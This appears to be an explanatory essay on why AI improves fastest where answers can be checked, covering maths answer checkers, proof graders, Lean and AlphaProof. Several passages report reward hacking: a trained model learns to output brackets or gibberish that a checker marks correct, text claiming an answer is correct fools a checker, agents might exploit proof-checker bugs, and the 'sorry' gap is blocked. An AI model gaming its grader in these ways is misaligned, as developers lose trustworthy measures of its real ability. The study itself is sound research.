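| Expensive | Judging a month of software work | More expert time, or a model that imitates the experts | Finding experts for the most advanced work |
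| Slow | Finding out whether a diet is healthy | Many trials at once | Waiting for each trial to finish |
| Contested | Judging whether a poem is beautiful | The opinions of a chosen audience | Satisfying people with other tastes |
| Open to deception | Deciding whether a program is secure | A search for flaws by people or models | Knowing that no flaws are left |

Training should improve AI sooner at tasks that are only expensive to check than at tasks that take years to check, because developers can raise more money but can't shorten the wait. Strategy memos are hard to classify because checking them seems to require expert judgment, but many contain predictions that will prove true or false within six months, so part of the difficulty is only delay.

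Subjective tasks aren't always hard to grade. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) excludes them because they have no objective standard. *LLM verification* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view, treating checking as easy when the truth lies in human judgment and hard when it lies in the outside world. Developers can learn whether people find a joke funny by asking some of them, but a panel can't determine whether a drug works by discussing it. The second view seems more useful for predicting what developers can train models to do. Checking becomes harder when people disagree about whose judgment counts.

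*Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task fuzzy if it is hard to evaluate, and separates tasks with an unclear goal from those where the goal is clear but it is hard to tell whether anyone has achieved it. A better grader would help with the second kind, but the first kind requires somebody to decide what they want, which may be most of the work.

Many important tasks have several of these problems. An expert can take a long time to assess a new research idea, other experts may disagree, and it can be years before anyone knows whether the idea was good. Solving one of the three problems may make little difference to training until someone also solves the others.

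### From "verifiable" to "labs care"

Within six months of publishing *Verifiability*, Karpathy had moved some way towards the view that developers' choices explain where AI improves fastest. On 20 April 2026, in a public interview at Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026*, an event for AI founders and researchers, he tried to explain why a model that can restructure a 100,000-line program will also advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, even though they need to bring the car.

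In the edited transcript in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) proposes that the answer is "some combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care'". Developers build more environments for skills that are worth more money, with code as the main example. Karpathy thinks many other checkable tasks have probably been left out because they aren't very useful. In a post on X ten days after the talk, Karpathy (2026) said this expanded the earlier account to include economics, but that he was "Still not 100% satisfied" with it.

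An AI-written summary above the transcript turns the idea into a formula that multiplies verifiability by training attention, data coverage and economic value. That is a much stronger claim than the one in the interview. If the factors multiplied, AI would not improve at all on a checkable task that developers ignored completely, even through skills carried over from other training.

Karpathy gives the example of chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. Many people attributed this to general progress, but Karpathy, recalling what seemed to be public information, says that OpenAI had added a large amount of chess data to pretraining. Chess was just as checkable when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, so checkability can't explain the difference between the two models. The example is evidence that developers' attention matters, but not that progress follows graders in particular, because developers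 can add game records for a model to imitate without building a grader.

Later in the same interview, Karpathy complains that code written by AI often works but is bloated, repetitive and brittle. He repeatedly prompted models to help him reduce a program that trains a small language model to its simplest form, but they couldn't do it. He guesses that RL includes no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one, and that nothing fundamental prevents improvement and the labs "just haven't done it yet".

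Here the field is the same and only the reward differs, which supports the choice explanation. A defender of the domain explanation could answer that elegance is harder to check than whether a program passes its tests, so the two skills also differ in nature. It would help to know whether anyone has tried hard to reward elegance and failed.

Karpathy also told the audience that "almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent", and that the real difference is how easy or hard it is to do. For writing, he imagines a council of model judges that would produce something reasonable. The qualifier "to some extent" matters a great deal, because a panel that agrees with good editors on ordinary drafts would count as a partial check, but it could stop agreeing with them once a model had trained against it for thousands of steps.

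In 2025, Toner named several of the same influences but gave more weight to the domain. Toner considered the ability to grade solutions at scale the main reason for the focus on coding and mathematics. Toner also noted that coding was already lucrative, that AI companies had plenty of programmers on staff, and that people tend to be impressed by success in mathematics because they find it difficult. Step-by-step reasoning is also especially useful in both fields.

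### What each explanation predicts

If the nature of the domain determines how fast AI improves, a small team with an ordinary budget should be able to take a neglected task that meets Wei's conditions for checkability, build a training environment for it, and see rapid improvement. Karpathy makes the same prediction and advises founders to look for valuable checkable tasks that the big developers have missed.

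In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) list eight candidate conditions, including how the result can be checked, whether software can simulate the setting, and how soon feedback arrives. They had a language model review 17,951 tasks from a US government database of occupations, rule out those that require a body, and score the rest from 1 to 10 on each condition. The average, rescaled to 0–100, is meant to show how feasible it is to train AI on the task with RL.

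Data entry keyers rank highest, at 76, closely followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Computing and mathematical occupations average 56.1, only slightly more than office and administrative work at 53.2. If these conditions largely determined progress, we would expect AI to advance about as fast in office work as in computing, unless developers were putting much more effort into computing.

The most interesting candidates are jobs such as power plant operator and railroad conductor. They involve little text, so they score low on older measures of AI exposure, but they have clear outcomes, a limited set of actions and immediate feedback from instruments. Developers may also have an economic reason to neglect them. People in the occupations that score high on this index and low on an older one earn about $76,000 on average, compared with $94,000 across all positions. Moreira Tomei and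 Klein Teeselink point out that building an environment is a fixed cost, which is harder to justify for jobs with low pay. They use the index to identify where RL can be used, and say that the timing depends on labour costs and investment.

The index doesn't measure the domain alone. Its scores for checking take account of recent advances in rubrics and model judges, so the same job would presumably have scored lower before people developed those methods. The eight conditions also tend to occur together, and a single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation between scores. So even if AI did improve fastest at high-scoring jobs, it would be hard to tell whether checking was the reason.

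Success with neglected tasks would not rule out the choice explanation either, because under that explanation a model should also improve once someone builds the training. Failure would be more informative, because verifier's law would be wrong or at least incomplete if a task met all five of Wei's conditions, a model could already do it some of the time, and serious training still achieved little.

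Heavy spending on hard-to-check tasks is a better test, because the two explanations predict different results. If checkability is a property of the domain, developers could spend heavily on graders for legal strategy or literary fiction and see little improvement. If it is a choice, that spending should produce roughly the kind of improvement seen in mathematics, perhaps at a higher price. The improvement has to be measured with something other than the grader used in training, because a model can learn to score well with that grader without getting better at the task.

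If the choice explanation is right, a field that has lagged for years should start to improve soon after someone builds a good grader for it, even though the field itself hasn't changed. A correlation between graders and progress isn't enough to show this, because developers presumably build graders first where it is easiest, and those may be the fields that would have improved fastest anyway. A new grader may also arrive just as models become good enough to succeed some of the time, in which case people will credit the grader with improvement that is partly due to pretraining.

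An early lead might sustain itself without any further decision by developers. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents an economic model in which data about a task builds up as a by-product of doing it. The data helps machines do their existing tasks better and helps to automate new ones. Toner describes a similar loop for AI agents. If people used agents widely, they could mark each result as a success or failure and developers could train on the marks, but people will only use an agent that is already fairly good. Coding agents could therefore have pulled ahead because they became useful first, even if another kind of work would have been just as easy to check.

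Both predictions become harder to test if skills spread between fields. In a 2025 essay, Toner asked where else developers can grade hard problems automatically, and how much the improvement in those areas will carry over to other tasks. Toner guessed that automatic grading would reach only a small share of what people want from AI, but that enough skill would carry over for small, hand-made sets of examples to be enough for the rest. In that case, AI could improve quickly in a field with no grader of its own, and neither the field's nature nor spending on graders for it would explain why.

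Comparisons within one field avoid some of these problems because they keep the subject and much of the pretraining data the same. Mathematics is a good first case because DeepSeek could check R1's final numerical answers but not its written proofs.

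## How are mathematical answers and written proofs graded?

Some mathematical results take almost no effort to check. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture is false. Alpöge had found a counterexample with Anthropic's model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* (2026).

The conjecture is about maps that turn $n$ complex numbers into $n$ others, where each output is a polynomial in the inputs. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches space around each point. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, nearby inputs have different outputs, so it is possible to undo the map locally. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, it is possible to undo the whole map. The counterexample, writing $u$ for $1+xy$, is

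$$F(x,y,z) = \big(u^3 z + y^2u(4+3xy),\;\; y + 3xu^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),\;\; 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z\big)$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, which algebra software can confirm almost instantly. But the map sends both $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ and $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, so the output does not determine the input. The last coordinate of the second point's image is $2 + 4.5 - 6.5 = 0$, and the other two are not much harder to compute.

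The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls this an "extremely quick verification", but considers it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the map. For a map of this degree, 1,329 coefficients of the determinant have to cancel out, but there are only 360 coefficients to adjust. Each of the map's three outputs is a polynomial of degree seven in three variables, which has 120 coefficients.

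This counterexample is about the strongest evidence for the view that mathematics is checkable by nature, because nobody needed to know the answer in advance. But the check is this easy only because one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. If the conjecture had been true, showing it would have required a proof that covered every such map. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions, and a proof there would be much harder to check than three polynomials.

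The check would also have been nearly useless as a reward for finding the counterexample, because almost every map a model proposed would have scored zero.

### Answer keys

Most training problems in mathematics require a value as the answer and come with an answer key. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems with known answers. Other training sets use problems from competitions such as the AIME.

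A developer can also have a model write the answer key. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) used a model to generate graduate-level problems in mathematics and physics and to answer each one eight times. They kept a problem only if at least five answers agreed, and ended up with 248,748 problems. Such a key will be wrong wherever the model repeats the same mistake, but producing it takes computing power rather than work by mathematicians.

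The program then has to check whether two expressions are equal. The simplest checkers mostly compare strings of characters, so they may treat $x+1$ and $1+x$ as different. Better ones find the final answer in the response, parse it into a symbolic expression, and use an algebra library to compare it with the answer key. According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), even parsing the key can change its meaning, and the popular checker Math-Verify can fail on unusual formatting or problems with several answers. A checker may also reject 180 minutes when the key is 3 hours. Aggarwal and colleagues saw one reject $-4in$ because the key had the same letters in a different order and typeface.

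Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often rule-based checkers misjudge answers. They took 1,000 problems from each of four training sets, collected two responses to each problem, and compared the checkers' judgments with those of GPT-4o, which had closely matched human judgments on a separate sample. When a checker accepted an answer, the answer was right more than 99% of the time. But the checkers recognised only 86% of right answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set. They also missed more right answers from stronger models, which can solve problems whose answers are harder to compare with the reference answer.

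These misses waste attempts and can also train the model against correct solutions. Suppose a model solves a problem in four of eight attempts, but the checker rejects one of the four because of its formatting. With GRPO, the rejected attempt should have an advantage of +1.00. It gets −0.77 instead, so the update makes that correct solution less likely.

Huang and colleagues reduced the problem by having a small language model reconsider every answer that the rules rejected. Training with this hybrid grader took about 26% longer but raised the average score on six benchmarks from 55.0 with rules alone to 57.3.

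They then fine-tuned a small model to be a better checker. It did better on a fixed set of responses but failed badly when used to train another model. After about 450 steps, the model being trained began to answer with a single bracket or a long string of gibberish, and the checker marked these answers as correct. The reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's assessment of the answers later fell steeply. Another trained checker, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, showed no sign of this problem.

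### The same problems with a different grader

Aggarwal and colleagues trained one small model on two sets of problems, using three different graders. One set is mainly competition problems with short answers. The other, their own, has more complicated answers, such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. Before training, the model's average score across several benchmarks was 13.3.

| Grader | After training on short answers | After training on complicated answers |
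|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| Small model trained to check answers | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a large general model | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of grader hardly mattered for the short answers. For the complicated ones, it determined whether the gain was small or large, even with the same problems and starting model. This is fairly direct evidence that the work put into graders matters, at least within mathematics.

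Another model judged part of the final test, which might favour a model trained with a similar grader. But scores on the 2024 AIME, where every answer is a whole number and can be checked without a model, show the same pattern. After training on the complicated answers, the model scored 22.7% if the large grader had marked its work during training and 5.5% if the rules had.

Training with the small trained checker made the model worse than it was before. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that even slight errors in a checker can ruin training. Reward hacking seems to me at least as likely a cause, because this checker is so easy to fool.

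Huang and colleagues got the same checker to accept wrong answers 22% of the time by adding text to the start of the answers, such as an assurance that the answer was correct.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Comparing a model's answer with the key, however accurately, does not check how the model reached it. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. If a model did this, RL would reinforce the cancelling along with the rest of the attempt. Multiple-choice questions make it easier to get the right answer by a bad method, because a model can work backwards from the options. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions, scores fell by 10–20%.

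Models trained on final answers can therefore be much worse at writing proofs than at finding answers. In *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), a small reasoning model scored 55.8% on Olympiad problems with final answers but only 20.4% on Olympiad proofs. The two tests use different problems, so the scores are only roughly comparable. But the evaluator who read the model's proofs often found circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications, and attributed them to too much training on final answers. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that such models are also poor judges of proofs and often accept ones with obvious flaws.

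### Gold medals without a published grader

Many problems have no final answer to compare. One from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad is to prove that, for any positive integers $k$ and $d$, every digit of $n^k$ in base $2n$ exceeds $d$ when $n$ is odd and large enough. The official solution shows that $n > 2^{k-1}(d+1)$ is large enough, but a response that only stated this bound would not be a proof.

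In July 2025, AI systems from two companies wrote proofs that earned gold-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which has six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's system, a version of Gemini Deep Think, scored 35 out of 42, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. A year earlier, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had reached silver level, but experts had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days. The 2025 system worked in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour limit for each session. IMO coordinators marked its proofs by the same criteria as the students'.

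An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35. Scientific American reports that the model had no tools or internet access, and that three former IMO medallists graded its proofs.

The companies disclosed little about how they trained these systems. Luong and Lockhart mention a collection of good solutions, some general hints in the instructions, and new RL techniques that can use theorem-proving data. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the company had not used a "narrow, task-specific methodology". Neither account explains how the developer graded proofs during training.

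### How DeepSeek trained a grader for proofs

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because they were hard to grade, but in November 2025 it published a detailed method for grading them. Shao and colleagues began with 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a competition mathematics website, and had an existing model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw.

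Shao and colleagues then used RL to train a verifier that writes a critique of a proof and scores the proof. If the experts' score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the verifier's reward is $1 - |s' - s|$, provided that its output follows the required format.

A verifier can still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while reporting faults that don't exist. To prevent this, experts also scored the critiques, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although this was measured by the same meta-verifier.

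The verifier could now act as the grader for a model that writes proofs. This model also has to assess its own work, and its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

where $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof and $R_Z$ measures the accuracy of the self-assessment. Suppose the verifier gives a proof 0.5. If the model scores its proof correctly and describes the faults accurately, it gets $0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62$. If it claims the proof is perfect, it gets at most $0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50$. Admitting a fault is better than hiding it, but fixing it is better still, since a correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1.

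As the proofs improve, their faults become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training examples. Experts labelled these at first, but Shao and colleagues later automated the work:

1. The verifier writes several independent critiques of each proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks every critique that reports a fault.
3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score.
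4. If no reported fault holds up, the proof gets 1.
5. Shao and colleagues discard any remaining proofs or send them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Experts marked these proofs, so the results can't be explained just by the model learning to score well with its own grader. The model used a lot of computing power, starting with 64 proofs per problem and revising them for up to 16 rounds.

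### Cheaper graders in 2026

Qu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, QED-Nano, using a small open model rather than people to grade its proofs. The grader followed seven-point marking schemes that Gemini 3 Pro had written, one for each of about 5,000 problems.

RL helped much more on one test than on the other. On a test of Olympiad proofs, imitating DeepSeek's proofs raised the model's score from 20.4% to 39.5%, and RL then raised it to 40.0%. On a second test, RL raised the score from 33.3% to 44.9%. An experienced evaluator read a sample of the proofs and found no clear evidence of reward hacking.

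In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely reused DeepSeek's reward for their Nemotron system but dropped the self-assessment part. Official graders gave the system 30 points at the 2026 IMO, one more than it needed for gold.

During the contest, two Nemotron models each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks. In a later test on 300 proofs, this rule accepted only 1.1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Requiring 14 of the 16 judgments would have cut the share of correct proofs rejected to 59.4%, but raised the share of incorrect proofs accepted to 17%. The stricter rule makes sense in a contest, where rejecting a correct proof only prolongs the search. As a training reward, the same rule would count most of the correct proofs in that sample as failures.

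These error rates are uncertain because a jury of three other AI models judged correctness. At the 2026 IMO, both the system's own verifier and this jury estimated a score of about 32, two points too high. Both gave too much credit to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders awarded one point each.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, compared models with human experts as graders. They planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which gave them 48 solutions to mark. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53.

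The planted errors were meant to be subtle, so these graders may do better on the mistakes that models usually make. But the drop to 0.53 suggests that much of what makes a proof checkable is prepared in advance. Olympiads produce solutions and marking schemes anyway, but a new theorem has neither.

### What made proofs easier to grade?

Proofs did not change between DeepSeek's training of R1 and November 2025, but by then DeepSeek had better models and had paid experts to help build a grader. Proof writing, which had seemed too hard to check, became a usable source of rewards, as the choice explanation predicts.

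But the work was also easier in mathematics than it would be in many other fields, such as business planning, where criticisms are usually harder to settle. Experts mostly agree on whether a proof is correct. A fault usually lies in a particular step, so a meta-verifier can check a criticism more easily than it could find the fault.

DeepSeek also built its verifier from a model it had already fine-tuned on reasoning in mathematics and code. Easy checks on final answers may therefore have helped DeepSeek develop the harder checks on proofs, and a field with no easy checks would have to develop its harder ones without that help.

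Adding model judges doesn't always catch the remaining errors. In tests of the Nemotron system, one accepted proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and an explicit counterexample refutes its conclusion. Three versions of the model judged the proof eight times each and gave it full marks all 24 times.

One alternative is to train the grader on labels from a more reliable source. *LeanPRM* (2026) does this with Lean, a proof assistant. It labels a written proof correct only if a Lean version of it passes the computer's check and a reviewing model confirms that the two versions match.

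## How much building did it take before a computer could check proofs?

Lean can check a proof without an answer key, a marking scheme or an expert reader. The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura created it in 2013. Over the next eleven years, hundreds of people translated mathematics into Lean's language, mostly for reasons unrelated to training AI. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which used Lean to check its proofs, reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with the help of a separate geometry system.

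### What a proof assistant checks

In a proof assistant, a person or a model writes both a statement and its proof in a formal language, and the software checks every step. One very simple theorem, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, use as an example, fits in three lines of Lean:

```
theorem swap_and (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
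  intro h
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

Read aloud, the first line is "for any two statements P and Q, if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true". The second is "suppose we have a proof, h, that both are true". The third is "then the right half of h, followed by the left half, is the proof we need".

Lean treats a statement as a type, which in programming means a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. Here the object has to be a pair, with a proof of Q first and a proof of P second. If the two are in the wrong order, Lean rejects the pair because it has a proof of P where a proof of Q belongs. The object for a hard theorem is far bigger, but Lean checks it in the same way.

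People rarely build these objects by hand. They use tactics, small programs that fill in one or more steps. On Lean's website, the proof that factorials are always positive takes one line because a tactic called grind does the routine reasoning. Tactics can be complicated and have bugs, but a small core program called the kernel checks the finished object. A mathematician who relies on a Lean proof therefore has to trust the kernel, but not the tactics or whoever wrote the proof.

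This is very useful in a grader for RL, where training pushes the model writing the proof toward whatever scores well. It also makes the kernel an obvious target. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people found very few serious kernel bugs for many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked to.

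Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, because a false proof is unlikely to get past several independent programs. There are now 36 checkers. Breitner also supervised Claude in writing one called con-leche, which has a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. That guarantee assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent and that the software used to run the checker works properly. No model that grades proofs in ordinary language has a guarantee like this. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche can check Lean's whole mathematical library in about 100 seconds.

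### Who built the library?

To be of much use, a kernel needs definitions to work with. Nobody can state a theorem about prime numbers in Lean until someone has defined a prime number, and modern mathematics relies on a very long chain of definitions. Most of these definitions are in Mathlib, a shared library that Lean's users started in 2017. By mid-2026, the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* listed 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems, from 588 contributors.

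Before AI could help, writing proofs that a computer could check was slow. An ordinary proof leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a formal proof has to include them or call a tactic that finds them. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) calls the ratio of their lengths the "de Bruijn factor" and suggests that it is very large in theoretical computer science. Proofs about software were slow to write too. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) reports that the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long proving things about their code as they did designing and writing it.

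The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how volunteers shared the work of formalizing the prime number theorem, which is about how primes become rarer among larger numbers. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich mapped out the proof, and software engineers with a few spare hours at the weekend each took on a piece. A two-week workshop in June 2025, with 57 early-career researchers, finished the formalization. Later users can build on every lemma the participants added to Mathlib, although mathematicians had first proved the theorem itself in 1896.

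Donors paid for much of the rest. In 2021, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson gave $20 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a centre focused on Lean. For years, de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich were the only people adding code to Lean itself. In 2023, they founded the non-profit Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), with funding that included $5 million from Simons Foundation International. In July 2025, Alex Gerko, the founder of the trading company XTX Markets, gave $10 million, which the FRO and Mathlib split equally. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* adds that XTX Markets is the founding donor of the AI for Math Fund, which Renaissance Philanthropy runs.

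### Was this an investment in AI?

At least until recently, AI developers did not do most of this building. People had been adding to Mathlib for seven years when AlphaProof competed at the IMO, and Google DeepMind could download it. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) thanks the contributors to Lean and Mathlib and acknowledges that AlphaProof would have been impossible without them.

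The motives changed once the library had proved useful for AI. Renaissance Philanthropy presented Gerko's gift partly as a way to provide data and infrastructure for AI tools. The Lean FRO's own history records a first donation from the AI company Harmonic in February 2026, and the largest donation the organisation had ever received, from an Amazon research group, in July.

Lean is good evidence that checks in mathematics took work to build, but poor evidence that AI developers chose to build them, because the developers used a check that other people had built for other purposes. In a field without a community like Lean's, a developer would have to fund all of that work.

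The main obstacle might be getting experts to agree on definitions, rather than money. The three gifts above add up to $35 million. If Mathlib's 588 contributors had each worked full time for a year at $150,000, their labour would have cost another $88 million. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, but a leading AI company could afford it either way. It would be harder to get experts to spend several years arguing over how to define things, and experts in another field might not be able to agree at all.

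### AlphaProof, from ordinary problems to formal proofs

Even with Lean and Mathlib available, building AlphaProof still took a lot of work. Hubert and colleagues first trained a network of 3 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. They then taught it to imitate about 300,000 individual proof steps from Mathlib.

RL requires practice problems, and few existed in Lean. Experts therefore formalized about 2,500 problems by hand, and Hubert and colleagues used these to train a version of the language model Gemini to translate other problems into Lean, a process called autoformalization. To improve the translator, they tested it on problems that experts had already formalized. If a quick run of AlphaProof could prove that a translation was equivalent to the expert's version, they added the translation to the training data. The translator eventually turned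 about one million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements.

Many of these statements were mistranslated. With one attempt at each of 50 representative IMO problems, the translator got only 60% right. The errors did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a well-defined problem.

For example, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which no natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so $a = b = c = 0$ is a counterexample. If a statement like this turned up in training, AlphaProof could disprove it. Lean would correctly reward the disproof, and the network would learn something true about a problem nobody had meant to set.

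On each attempt, the system gives the network a statement and chooses at random whether the network should prove or disprove it. The network receives what remains to be shown and suggests tactics. Lean runs them and rejects any that fail. A search program explores the more promising branches, much as DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero did in chess and Go. The attempt ends when Lean verifies a complete proof or disproof, or when the computing budget runs out.

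The reward is −1 for each tactic, so a proof that takes 12 steps scores −12. If a step splits the goal into two parts that need five and nine more steps, the return from that point is −9 rather than −14, because only the longer part counts. This encourages the network to split problems into parts of similar difficulty. The network could have cheated by using Lean's keyword "sorry", which lets people leave a gap in an unfinished proof, so Hubert and colleagues made the training environment reject any tactic that relies on it.

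The network then learns from the steps in the successful proofs and disproofs, mixed with some of the original examples from Mathlib. Failed attempts don't affect the update, whereas GRPO uses them to make similar attempts less likely. Both methods need problems of the right difficulty, so AlphaProof spends more time on new statements and those it has solved on some recent attempts but not on others, and less on statements it always or never proves.

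For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to train after it has seen the problem. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof trains on these along with the original. Even if the original is too hard to yield any reward at first, some of the variants can be easy enough to do so. This would be very expensive if people had to grade the variants or write answers to them, but Lean can check a proof of a statement that no person has seen.

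This is how the results improved as Hubert and colleagues used more computing power, measured in time on TPUs, which are Google's AI chips:

| Computing power per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

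The last row used 360,000 times as much computing power per problem as the first. In preparation, autoformalization took about 100,000 TPU-days and the main RL stage about 80,000. Translating the problems into formal language therefore took more computing power than training the system to solve them. At an assumed price of $2 per TPU-hour, the two stages together would have cost about $8.6 million.

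### What the library couldn't express

At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the two judges of AlphaProof's work accepted these translations because they cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems. In a side experiment, the autoformalizer correctly translated three of the five problems that AlphaProof attempted, the same three that AlphaProof went on to prove. Those three proofs and AlphaGeometry 2's solution to the geometry problem earned 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold.

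AlphaProof didn't attempt the geometry problem because Mathlib lacked some of the necessary concepts, such as incircles (the circles that fit exactly inside triangles). Many Olympiad geometry problems were impractical even to state in Mathlib. Geometry has had axioms since Euclid, and its proofs are as certain as those in algebra. But AlphaProof couldn't practise it properly because nobody had yet built that part of the library. This is what we would expect if developers' choices explain where AI improves fastest.

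The two problems AlphaProof failed to solve were both in combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging things. Combinatorics was also difficult to formalize. The experts failed to translate one of the problems on the first day, and in earlier tests the autoformalizer succeeded on 33.3% of combinatorics problems and 81.3% of algebra problems. AlphaProof's best scores on past IMO problems were also lower in combinatorics (20.3%) than in algebra (72.6%). Poor translations may have left AlphaProof with worse practice material in combinatorics, but the problems may also be harder for a system that builds proofs one tactic at a time. The scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

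### A proof too long to read

By autumn 2026, AI had made formalization much less work. Anthropic announced in September that Claude had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and that the formalization ran to more than 13 million lines. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to formally verify their own papers.

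On 20 November, Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Under the hypothesis, every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof existed only as 17 million lines of Lean.

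A person reading the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis at one line per second, without sleeping, would need 197 days to finish. One independent kernel checked it in less than 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, several checkers had accepted the proof, and two separate tools had confirmed that it proved exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib. The checkers worked from an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere with them.

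On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) checked both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Six kernels accepted the short one in a five-hour run.

This result is strong evidence for Lean's value as a final check but weaker evidence for its value as a training reward. A model could have learned to find such a proof mostly from other rewards and used Lean to catch its mistakes along the way. AlphaProof is better evidence for Lean as a training reward, since almost everything it learned after imitating Mathlib came from proofs that Lean had verified.

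### Is it the right theorem?

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether the statement means what mathematicians intended. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts only about twenty lines that someone has to read for the Riemann proof and its extension to a wider family of functions.

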